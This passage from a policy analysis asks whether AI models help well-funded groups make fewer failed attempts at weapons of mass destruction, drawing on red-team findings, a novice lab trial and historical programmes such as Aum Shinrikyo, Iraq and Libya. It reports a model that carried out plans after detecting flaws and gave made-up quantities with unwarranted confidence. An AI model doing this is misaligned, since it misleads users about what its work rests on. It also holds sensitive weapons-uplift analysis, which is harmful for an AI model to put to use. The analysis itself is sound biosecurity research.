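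The practice argument best fits a group that has money but little relevant experience and works covertly with living organisms, as Aum Shinrikyo did. It also applies to some extent to nuclear weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites interviews from the 1990s in which American weapons scientists said that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. The argument is much weaker for software, where practice is cheap and gives almost immediate results.

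The money argument applies to an established state programme with experienced teams and a secure budget. Its staff can judge AI's advice, but they can also ask colleagues, and the programme can wait. AI may still save it time or widen its aims.

Many funded groups fall between these cases. A new state programme, or a rich private group with several trained scientists, may employ competent people who have never worked on weapons and who, despite the group's money, lack one or two specialities. They know enough to use a model's advice critically. Neither argument gives much reason to expect AI to be useless to them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself objects mainly to people who treat each new technology as if it removed every barrier. She wants them to ask whether it helps not at all, by half a percent or by 10%, and she agrees that 10% would be a lot.

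## The case that AI saves funded groups many failed attempts

Other analysts think AI could help these groups a great deal. When the Belfer Center lists what AI and related tools can reduce for somebody making a biological weapon, it includes the number of iterations as well as expertise, time and cost. The argument for expecting fewer failed attempts has four premises:

1. Many failures come from errors that people can describe and diagnose.
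2. AI now helps with that diagnosis.
3. AI gives more to users who already know more.
4. Funded groups have the trained staff and facilities that novices lack.

Together these imply that AI saves the most attempts for groups that can already afford to make many.

### Errors that people can describe

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge and say that safety assessments that rely on its importance may create a false sense of security. They argue that technical projects succeed because of certain elements that a language model can describe in words.

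Brent and McKelvey draw on historical cases and on dialogues with three models from 2024. The historical cases are a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive, and past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses. The dialogues, with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, concern one laboratory task, which Brent and McKelvey treat as a test case for similar tasks. They judge the models' guidance accurate and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. If they are right about models from 2024, the conclusion should hold more strongly for the much more capable models of 2026.

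These cases may be unrepresentative, and one success is weak evidence of how hard a task is. If 20 untrained people each had a 5% chance of making the same explosive, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded, and researchers would study that person. Chemical reactions also tend to be more predictable than living organisms, and documented procedures are probably easier to describe than the rest. The dialogues show what information a user can get from a model, but not what the user can then do with it. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that assessments tend to underrate the work of integrating the stages of a programme. Good answers about a single task are not evidence that a group can do that work.

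But the argument about funded groups depends on a much weaker claim than Brent and McKelvey's. It holds even if tacit knowledge matters, as long as people can describe the causes of a fair share of failures. Suppose a group's attempts succeed 10% of the time, so it needs ten on average. If half of its failures have a describable cause and AI helps it prevent half of those, its success rate rises to about 33% and it needs about three attempts.

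This calculation is generous because it assumes that each failed attempt had only one fault. If describable and indescribable faults are equally common and occur independently, many attempts have both. Halving the describable faults then raises the success rate to only about 21%, and the group needs 4.8 attempts. That is still fewer than half as many as before, even though AI does nothing about the indescribable faults. The actual share of describable faults is a matter of opinion and surely varies between weapons.

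### Help with diagnosis

The evidence that AI helps with diagnosis comes mostly from written tests. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio was shocked when a model first outperformed most of the experts. He told Transformer that people may call this kind of knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many separate facts in their heads without connecting them to years of experience. A language model can hold them without that experience. If he is right, some of what practitioners learned through repeated failure was information, and experience helped them remember it. This would explain how a system that has never worked in a laboratory can answer such questions. It would not cover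 manual skills, such as transferring tiny amounts of liquid.

A written question is also easier to answer because its writer has already chosen which details to mention. In a laboratory, somebody has to notice the relevant detail before asking about it, and a person who doesn't know what matters may leave it out. The same model could therefore diagnose problems well for an experienced team but poorly for a beginner.

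### Larger gains for people who know more

The most direct evidence that experts benefit more from AI help comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Chemical red-teamers, specialists who probe a model for dangerous capabilities, found that Mythos 5 performed well on scientific tasks, and that it helped users more if they knew more and were better at getting good work out of it. Anthropic reached similar conclusions about biology. It expects the model to speed up work "even (or perhaps especially)" for experts, and it found that the model's capabilities fell quickly when users steered it badly. Transformer found much the same in Google's and Anthropic's tests of two earlier models, which generally sped up experts' research but confused novices.

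Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop a new biological weapon faster and make them substantially more likely to succeed. This deserves some weight, since a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. But Anthropic gives no figure, and its conclusion concerns novel weapons. The conclusion also refers to a team's overall chance of success, which could rise because faster work allows more attempts, even if each attempt is as likely to fail as before. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the biological designs would work.

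The claim that performance grows with expertise is also ambiguous, because experts may get better results with AI simply because they get better results with or without it. The relevant measure is how much people improve over what they would have done alone, and one of Anthropic's exercises suggests that specialists do not always improve the most. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with somebody skilled in using language models, worked on a defensive problem in crop disease. Three were generalists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams in scientific quality and feasibility.

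With six teams, this result could easily be luck. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Still, the result fits Anthropic's interpretation that the model may have made up for missing specialist knowledge. The generalists also had doctorates and could judge much of what they read. So general scientific competence may increase the benefit of using the model, while deep knowledge of the particular problem may reduce it because a specialist already knows some of what the model provides. If so, a competent team that lacks one speciality would gain the most.

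Which users gain more also depends on the measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's success rate per attempt from 1% to 3% and an expert team's from 30% to 50%. The novice's expected number of attempts falls from 100 to 33, while the team's falls from 3.3 to 2, so AI saves the novice far more attempts. But if each can fund only three attempts, the novice's chance of at least one success rises from 3% to 9%, while the team's rises from 66% to 88%. AI therefore saves funded groups many failed attempts only if their success rate was low to begin with. It saves an already skilled team few attempts, though these may be very expensive.

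Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says AI amplifies the expertise of established organisations but doesn't remove the need for it, according to Digi24, a Romanian site summarising a Guardian article. She considers this the most serious current concern, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek account of the same article. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

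Lentzos has in mind researchers who use AI to make existing pathogens more dangerous. That is a reason to worry about capable groups, but such a group may attempt something harder than before and fail more often. Amplified expertise can lead to a more dangerous weapon, fewer failures or both, and people who use the phrase seldom say which they mean.

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on in January, has the same ambiguity. He remarks that people with expertise might be able to cause destruction on a larger scale, without saying how often they would fail on the way. This adds to his main worry, which is that a powerful model gives intelligence to malicious people of average ability. Axios reports that he expects AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its present rate.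 The models of 2026 give more help to people who know more, but that advantage would shrink if his forecast came true, because a user's own knowledge would matter less and less.

### Staff and facilities

The last premise seems the easiest to accept. A funded group can pay for a laboratory or workshop and employ people who can use a model's answers. A University of Cambridge analysis of AI-enabled biological threats argues that AI's usefulness depends partly on an actor's existing capabilities and its "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to take in and apply outside knowledge. A group with several trained people can compare a model's suggestion with their experience, try it, and return with a better question, none of which a novice can usually do.

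A well-funded group may still lack people who can use what it buys. Libya could pay for centrifuge equipment, but much of it stayed in its crates because the country lacked people who could use it. A programme like that would benefit from AI more as a novice would, at least until it had trained its staff.

Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, reaches the opposite conclusion about well-resourced groups. He argues that access to materials is among the main limits, and that AI will make little difference to somebody who already has the materials and facilities to produce a weapon, Digi24 reports. He and Lentzos agree that well-equipped groups are the ones that could succeed, but disagree about how much can still go wrong once a group has its equipment. Well-equipped programmes have a long record of failure, which suggests that a lot can. This counts against Pačesa's view,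 but it does not show that AI would prevent those failures.

Some of Anthropic's red-teamers said that Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. A group with a good laboratory can still lack such a consultant, particularly if it has to recruit in secret. Anthropic thinks that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas".

This premise is in some tension with the one about describable errors. A mature programme with excellent staff has probably already eliminated most of the errors that its people can describe. Its remaining failures are more likely to come from variable materials, living organisms or problems that nobody understands, and a model helps less with those. A group with no competent staff makes many describable errors but cannot use the advice. The argument works best for groups between these extremes, such as a new programme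 whose scientists are well trained but are doing this kind of work for the first time.

### Would a skilled team correct the model or follow it into failure?

Anthropic also lists what it sees as Mythos 5's weaknesses. The model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, but it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It tended to accept the user's framing and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw optimistic plans, and it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. In one trial with five mixed teams, every plan had critical gaps.

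Anthropic cites these limitations as reasons for judging that the model does not replace world-class experts. The question for a funded group is whether its own people would make up for them. Again with invented numbers, suppose a team succeeds in 30% of its attempts without AI, then starts consulting a model before each attempt. Half of the time, the advice is good and raises the chance of success to 50%. The other half of the time, the advice is bad. If somebody spots the problem, the team works without the advice and its chance stays at 30%. Otherwise, the attempt is certain to fail.

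| Share of bad advice the team spots | Success rate | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 30% | 3.3 |
| None | 25% | 4.0 |
| One third | 30% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 38.5% | 2.6 |

An AI model saves a careful team some failed attempts but causes extra ones for a team that believes its answers too readily. The latter apparently happened to novices in a laboratory trial. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

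A skilled team would spot some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. Its members should recognise most factual errors in their own field and would discount an absurdly short timetable, but they would have more trouble with numbers. Anthropic's chemical testers found that Mythos 5 presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and that they could tell which only by working the quantities out again independently. This takes specialists' time, which is often what the group was hoping to save. A team also has the most reason to ask for advice in a speciality it lacks, where it is least able to check the answers.

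A group trying to make a known weapon doesn't need new ideas, so a model's weak originality matters little. Its tendency toward complicated designs could set the group back much more. In the earlier chain of seven steps with even odds at each, a group that can check and repeat each step needs 14 step-attempts on average. If a model's design added two more steps of the same difficulty, that group would need 18. A group that learns of failure only at the end would go from 896 step-attempts to about 4,600. An experienced team might well simplify the design before starting, but a team trying something for the first time may not know which parts it can leave out.

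Expertise offers the least protection when the team's own approach is wrong. A colleague might object to the whole idea, but a model that extends whatever framing it receives will help the team pursue it, and can offer a plausible minor reason for every failure. In the earlier example, a group that gave its approach even odds of being sound should have lowered this to about 14% after five failures. If it blamed three of them on small mistakes and counted only the other two, its estimate would still be 33%. It would then probably continue for longer, and a rich group could do so for years. Good scientists can also make this error without AI, especially in a programme where managers punish bad news, so a model that agreed with everyone would make an existing problem worse.

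Of the model's limitations, its poor recovery from error matters most for repeated attempts, because each new attempt has to respond to what went wrong before. Yet Anthropic has evidence that the model can learn from earlier attempts. On a computer-based biological design task, Mythos 5 did better on most measures when it received scored reports of those attempts. Each report included a clear numerical result, whereas a reviewer's objection has to be understood and a failed physical attempt often gives no clear result. This suggests that the model learns well from failures that somebody has already measured, and a skilled team would have to do that measuring.

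These are the weaknesses of one model in June 2026, and some may already be smaller. But the low feasibility scores of the plans made with Mythos 5.2 suggest that over-optimism, at least, has persisted through two updates. For now, a skilled team that uses the model as a quick but unreliable assistant can probably expect to save some attempts, but one that relies on it to judge whether the whole approach is sound could easily lose more attempts than it saves.

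## What past programmes show about money and failure

Past programmes can show whether money and persistence get a group past its failures, which is the assumption behind the money argument. None of them had AI, so we cannot learn from them what a model would have added.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the fullest test of this outside a state. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1995 statement by US Senate investigators, put the cult's assets at more than $1 billion and its membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide, with three times as many members in Russia as in Japan. It also found that the cult recruited scientists and technical experts in both countries. Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, gives about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, which fits the lower end of the Senate range. He says only that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on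 unconventional weapons, so its weapons budget was probably a small part of the often-repeated billion in assets.

Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had shown little interest in the biological programme because it had apparently hurt nobody. The interviews began about 18 years after the first attempts, so the dates and quantities may be inaccurate.

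Aum made three rounds of biological attempts. The first followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won few votes. It tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid. Members sprayed large amounts of the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other targets, but nobody appears to have fallen ill. That autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its facilities.

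The cult started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in 1993 it released tons of material without causing any known human casualties. Later in 1993 it began a third round, returning to the toxin and using small quantities against individuals and a subway station, but this also failed. The cult changed its agent and some of its methods between rounds, but the results did not improve.

Three failures are weaker evidence than they seem. A group with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row one time in eight. These rounds were also not independent, since largely the same people ran them with the same habits.

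Bleek considers causes involving materials, skill and haste, and expects that if the cult had overcome any one of them, others would still have stopped its biological programme. Failures of this kind are hard to learn from. If an attempt has four faults and each is enough to ruin it, a group that corrects three of them still fails, and it cannot tell that it has come closer unless it can check its steps separately.

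But Aum also ignored evidence it did have. Bleek reports that mice exposed to the first product showed no effects, and that a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. The cult sprayed the product anyway. In terms of the seven-step chain, Aum had some of the information that a group able to check its steps would have, but it acted like a group that learns of failure only at the end.

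The cult's organisation probably made this worse, because the people best placed to tell its head, Shoko Asahara, that something had failed were often responsible for the failure. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), top leaders worked on the weapons programmes day to day, even driving the trucks, and often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara.

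### What kept the cult going

Bleek finds that repeated failure did not deter the cult and that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it. It had first secretly disposed of the body of a follower who drowned by accident, then murdered individuals, and then tried to poison whole districts. Members who had taken part in the earlier crimes could not easily leave. Money paid for further attempts, but fear of prosecution and loyalty to Asahara must also explain why trained people kept working on weapons that did not work.

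Police inaction gave the cult a great deal of time. Officers took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from a release in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The 2011 CNAS study calls Japanese policing "remarkably lax", but says that the occasional police action was very disruptive and led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. Danzig calls the cult's paranoia an important disruptive factor. In 1990 an unrelated arrest stopped work on an unfinished chemical weapons plant, even though the police had no idea that the plant was on the land they were investigating.

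Aum eventually killed people with sarin, a nerve agent it had pursued alongside its biological work. Its 1994 attack in Matsumoto, aimed at judges in a case involving the cult, killed eight people, and its March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13, according to Fox News. Other counts differ by about one, presumably because some victims died years later. Arrests after the subway attack ended the programme.

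The CNAS study attributes this success mainly to persistence, saying in a passage that Fox News quotes, "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". Danzig compares the danger to Russian roulette, in which a player can pull the trigger many times before reaching a loaded chamber. The comparison fits many groups trying different things better than it fits a single group repeating a hopeless approach, which may have no loaded chamber. Aum's persistence succeeded in the programme where it had a workable approach, and its three rounds of biological failure contributed little to that except perhaps a reason to concentrate on chemistry. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

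Aum backed more than one approach, as American officials had done on a larger scale with fissile material during the war. This was one of the clearest advantages that money gave it. A poorer group that had put everything into the biological programme might have had nothing left by 1993.

The study also gives a rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum took much longer. It was already building chemical production facilities in the autumn of 1990 and first killed people with sarin in 1994, nearly four years later, though with interruptions. If the rule describes how long competent people need when nothing disturbs them, most of the difference came from errors, stoppages and poor management. "Weeks" is not a realistic estimate for a real covert group.

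### An army and a superpower

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. From 2014 it held much of Syria and Iraq, had about 30,000 fighters, and could tax and extort a population larger than New York City's. It did not have to hide its workshops from the local police. No reliable budget or staff figure for its chemical weapons work is public, but a shortage of money was probably not the main problem.

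The Islamic State's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led operations against that network, the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. The Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it also produced mustard gas, though of lower quality than the armies of the First World War had used. Making a warfare agent was an advance on misusing an industrial chemical, but after about a decade of attempts by the two organisations, the weapons were still crude. This was probably because of limited skill and the difficulty of doing careful work during a war. The effort ended as the group lost its territory.

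Holding territory therefore helped less than one might expect. A group that held territory didn't need to hide its work from neighbours, but hostile air forces could bomb its sites. Aum, which had quiet premises and faced negligent police, carried out a more lethal attack with fewer people.

The Soviet biological programme had a superpower's backing and lasted for decades. It employed tens of thousands of people at its height and continued in secret after the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Its total cost is uncertain. It produced weapons, but slowly. The plant that took five years eventually succeeded because the state could wait and could send the original designers to help.

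The Soviet programme also continued after an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A private group would probably not have survived such an accident. The programme officially ended in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Of all the cases here, it best supports the claim that enough money and time overcome failure, but few groups could spend that much.

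### Iraq and Libya

Iraq's nuclear programme is a useful case because its resources rose sharply after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. The programme had 400 scientists and $400 million before the strike, and grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards, according to figures by the political scientist Dan Reiter that appear in CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012).

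Iraq's early programme accomplished little. The Arms Control Association reports that Saddam Hussein arrested one senior scientist in 1979 for alleged links to a banned party, and another in 1980 for complaining about the first arrest. War with Iran then drained the country's resources. CNAS adds that Saddam had not yet decided on a full weapons programme, so the poor results of this period partly reflect a lack of purpose.

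Iraq's nuclear programme had far more money and still moved slowly. Braut-Hegghammer's article *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), based on her book *Unclear Physics*, describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons programme.

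Progress improved after a reorganisation and after Kamil bought equipment abroad, ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help. Iraq then invaded Kuwait in 1990 and began a crash programme. That autumn, Kamil told Saddam that they were close to having a weapon, which was untrue. The Gulf War interrupted the effort, and years of sanctions and inspections ended it.

Braut-Hegghammer and CNAS both think Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* concludes that Iraq had reached the threshold of a weapons capability after a decade, despite "gross inefficiencies". On this reading, Iraq made up for poor management with money, but at an enormous price, and it was still several years from a weapon. The extra money came with a stronger political decision, the reorganisation and the foreign equipment, so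 its separate effect is impossible to isolate. The Israeli attack had also pushed Iraq onto a more difficult technical route, and part of the larger budget only covered that added difficulty.

Libya is the clearest case of a well-funded programme failing. Muammar Gaddafi's government pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 and spent enormous sums on equipment, though Braut-Hegghammer gives no total. Libya had too few scientists and could not educate enough, so it hired foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Egypt and Libya. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the government could hardly dismiss them because it had no replacements. Scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s but made no progress.

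Libya's nuclear programme kept starting over instead of building on earlier attempts. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes it as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the state was so weak. After thirty-three years the programme had produced very little, and the government gave it up in a deal with the United States and Britain, hoping for relief from sanctions and better relations.

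At the end of the Libyan programme, its head and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both estimated that it had been five years away from a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer considers this unrealistic, and other officials told her that it had not been much of a programme at all. Leaders who don't know how close they are to a weapon can't judge whether another attempt is worth paying for.

She attributes both failures to the way the two leaders ruled. To protect themselves, they weakened the institutions that could have planned and reviewed a complicated project, and neither knew enough nuclear science to recognise when their scientists were misleading them. In a talk summarised by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she also argued that neither leader had made the bomb his top priority, which is a somewhat different explanation. A state held back by weak institutions may keep failing however much it wants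 the weapon, but one held back by its leader's priorities could succeed if those changed. Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait fits the explanation about priorities, and Libya's broken telephones and photocopiers fit the one about institutions.

### Programmes that succeeded

Iraq and Libya may be unusual. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now develop a basic centrifuge for enriching uranium without foreign help. He bases this on the machine's technical characteristics, the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, and declassified American and British government studies. In an interview about the paper for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says technology was once a barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools improved. More than a dozen countries developed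 centrifuges independently.

Kemp thinks the one remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes, and he names only Libya's, and possibly Iraq's, as cases where the state's own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held it back. The two best-known failures are therefore exceptions in his sample. He and Braut-Hegghammer agree about what went wrong in both, but her cases suggest that bad organisation is a common obstacle, while his suggest that it stops perhaps one programme in ten.

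His result is also limited because a state with a working centrifuge must do more work to build a weapon, and countries such as Italy and Sweden never went further. The states that began centrifuge programmes were probably more capable than those that never tried, so their record cannot prove that nearly all states could do the same. That claim depends on the technical analysis.

Some states also built nuclear weapons after long delays or a poor first test. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972 and first tested in 1998, although it could probably have built a device years earlier. Its programme started with centrifuge designs taken from Europe, so the case does not support Kemp's point about foreign help, but it shows that a state with modest means can persist for a long time and succeed. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a much smaller yield than planned, but the country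 carried on and its later tests were far larger.

In these successes, as in Iraq's late progress, the states kept a stable aim and a group of experienced people long enough to apply what they learned from one attempt to the next. Libya had the money and time but lacked that continuity.

The history Kemp describes may also be the closest precedent for a technology that makes attempts easier. If he is right, better tools put enrichment within reach of most states, but most of the states that mastered it chose not to build weapons. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. But easier technology would presumably still have meant fewer failures for a state that had already decided to build one.

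### What the record leaves out

The known cases are a poor sample of all attempts. Non-state programmes mostly become public after police find them or after an attack. Groups that quietly gave up, or that made something but never used it, leave little trace.

If ten competent groups and ten incompetent ones start programmes, and the authorities or the press eventually learn of eight of the incompetent groups but only two of the competent ones, 80% of the known groups are incompetent, even though only half of those that tried were. A historian working from the known programmes could wrongly conclude that most programmes are run incompetently.

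The bias can also go the other way. If 20 groups try, 15 give up unnoticed, four are arrested and one carries out an attack, the public record shows five groups and a success rate of 20%, when the true rate is 5%. Nobody knows which bias is larger. But a successful mass-casualty attack would be very hard to hide, so the lack of large biological attacks by non-state groups is evidence that few groups have both had such a weapon and chosen to use it.

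The sample is also tiny, since Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread an aerosol biological weapon or anthrax. One was by Aum, which had vast wealth but little relevant skill and killed nobody with biological weapons. The other was the set of anthrax letters posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that one man was responsible, a researcher at a government laboratory who had worked with anthrax throughout his career. He spent almost nothing of his own money. This fits the view that skill matters more than money, but two cases cannot establish it, and the researcher had the use of a state laboratory.

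The selection works differently for states, because a nuclear test makes a success public, while an abandoned programme may stay in the archives for decades. Even large programmes can stay hidden while they run. According to CNAS, inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war were shocked by how much it had built.

Several of these programmes also stopped for reasons that had little to do with whether they worked. War interrupted Iraq's, arrests ended Aum's and a diplomatic deal ended Libya's. Statisticians call such cases censored, because observation stops before the outcome and the number of attempts needed remains unknown. Aum's biological programme had failed three times by 1993. Nobody knows whether a fourth or a tenth round would have succeeded, so counting the cult simply as a failure assumes that its programme could never have worked.

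### Which failures would better advice have prevented?

The answers in the table are inferences from these histories, and none of the historians and analysts above tested them. The table covers only broad kinds of failure.

| Failure | Kind | Would better advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's lead biologist worked outside his own speciality | Skill | Partly: it might have exposed some errors, but could not supply practice |
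| Aum used a product that its own tests had shown to be harmless | Haste and leadership | Probably not: members already had the evidence |
| Aum's leaders exaggerated their progress | Leadership | No |
| The Islamic State's weapons stayed crude | Skill and wartime conditions | Perhaps partly |
| Iraqi scientists hid delays and blamed rivals | Organisation | No |
| Libya lacked staff and could not maintain its equipment | Skill and organisation | A little, for staff who came to work |

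Aum's lead biologist was close to the type of user who seems to gain most from AI. CNAS describes him as a virologist with little experience of the bacteria the cult was using, so he had scientific training but lacked the relevant speciality. A good adviser might have told him early on that his approach was unsound. On Bleek's account, the other obstacles would have remained, and the advice might not have reduced the danger at all. If the cult had given up on biology in 1990 instead of 1993, it could have put more effort into sarin sooner.

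Aum probably would not have listened to good advice, and a lack of it was not the group's main problem, given the other projects it funded. Members travelled to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings about machines that cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

Secrecy is harder to classify. Aum avoided ordinary suppliers for fear of leaving a trail, and no adviser could have removed that risk. Secrecy also cuts people off from what their colleagues know. A model could supply the published part of that knowledge, but not colleagues' recent unpublished findings.

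AI might also have given the leaders themselves better advice. Saddam and Gaddafi both realised that their scientists were giving them selective information and tried to get round this, with mixed results. A leader with a capable model could ask it whether a promised breakthrough was specific enough to check, or whether an excuse for a delay made sense. That could have saved Iraq some of the years between the vague promise of 1985 and the admission of failure. But it would only have worked if the reports given to the model were honest, and the scientists who deceived Saddam would have written those reports too.

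## Whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed

Direct evidence of how much a model helps an attempt has to come from trials that compare people who use one with people who don't. One large trial did this in a real laboratory. Its participants were novices, but the organisers gave them much of what a funded group would have to buy.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models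 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks with benign materials, three of which formed the core sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, received no technical instruction and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

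Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it was without AI, and also with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

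The organisers had expected many more people to finish, planning for 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. They overestimated how well novices would do, and apparently also how much AI would help. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that even if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high.

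Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI raised the success rate per attempt by that much, a group would need about 30% fewer attempts, but the interval runs from 62% fewer to 35% more.

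The trial measured whether people succeeded at all within eight weeks, with repeated attempts allowed, rather than how often each attempt succeeded. In one core task, 55.3% succeeded without AI and 68.8% with it, about 1.25 times as many. If everyone had time for five attempts, these figures would imply a success rate per attempt of about 15% without AI and 21% with it, which is 1.4 times as high. If people with AI made more attempts, some of the difference would come from speed rather than better attempts.

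The trial is unusually useful here because it recorded the number of attempts. In that task, people with AI needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of attempts for the other tasks or for the core sequence, although a comparison based on nine finishers was very unlikely to detect one. The positive result is somewhat fragile, because the difference in success rates for that task narrowly missed statistical significance and reached it only when the analysis excluded people with poor attendance. Since the trial compared several tasks, one such result could also be due to chance.

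In some ways the participants resembled a funded group without experts. They had premises, equipment, supplies and free attempts, and about 94% of them still did not finish. But each had at most 156 hours, just under four working weeks, while a funded group could continue for years. Nobody knows how many more participants would have finished with more time, so the trial is censored in the same sense as Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. The organisers also set up the laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to combine the stages.

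### Why better steps need not mean more finishers

People with AI did get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Somebody who gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead, so the 21 results are not independent evidence. Still, the study's model puts the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

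Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains how this can happen without more people finishing. To finish, a participant has to succeed at every core task, as in the seven-step chain. When only about 6% finish, different outcomes for one or two people can reverse the result.

If AI had improved only the task where it seemed to help most, and success at each task did not depend on the others, the chance of finishing the sequence would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one more finisher in a group of 77. A group that size with the better odds would still have four or fewer finishers nearly one time in four, so the trial's main result does not rule out a real improvement at single tasks.

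Multiplying the estimated gains for each task would also be wrong. If three tasks were independent and success at each became 1.4 times as likely, success at the whole sequence would become almost three times as likely. Hong and colleagues' model puts the gain for the core sequence at only about 1.3 times, again with a wide interval. This is probably partly because success at different tasks is correlated. The few people who could do the hardest task could mostly do the easier ones anyway, so help with the easier ones led few additional people to complete the sequence.

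Unlike the participants, who worked alone, a team can give each task to several people and use the best result. Suppose three independent tasks each have a 40% chance of success. A person working alone completes all three 6.4% of the time. If five people try each task and can pass on finished work, the team completes all three 78% of the time. If AI raised the chance of success at each task to 50%, the lone worker's chance would almost double to 12.5%, while the team's would rise to 91%. These figures overstate the team's chances, because colleagues with the same training often make the same mistakes. But they show that results from people working alone can't be assumed to apply to a team.

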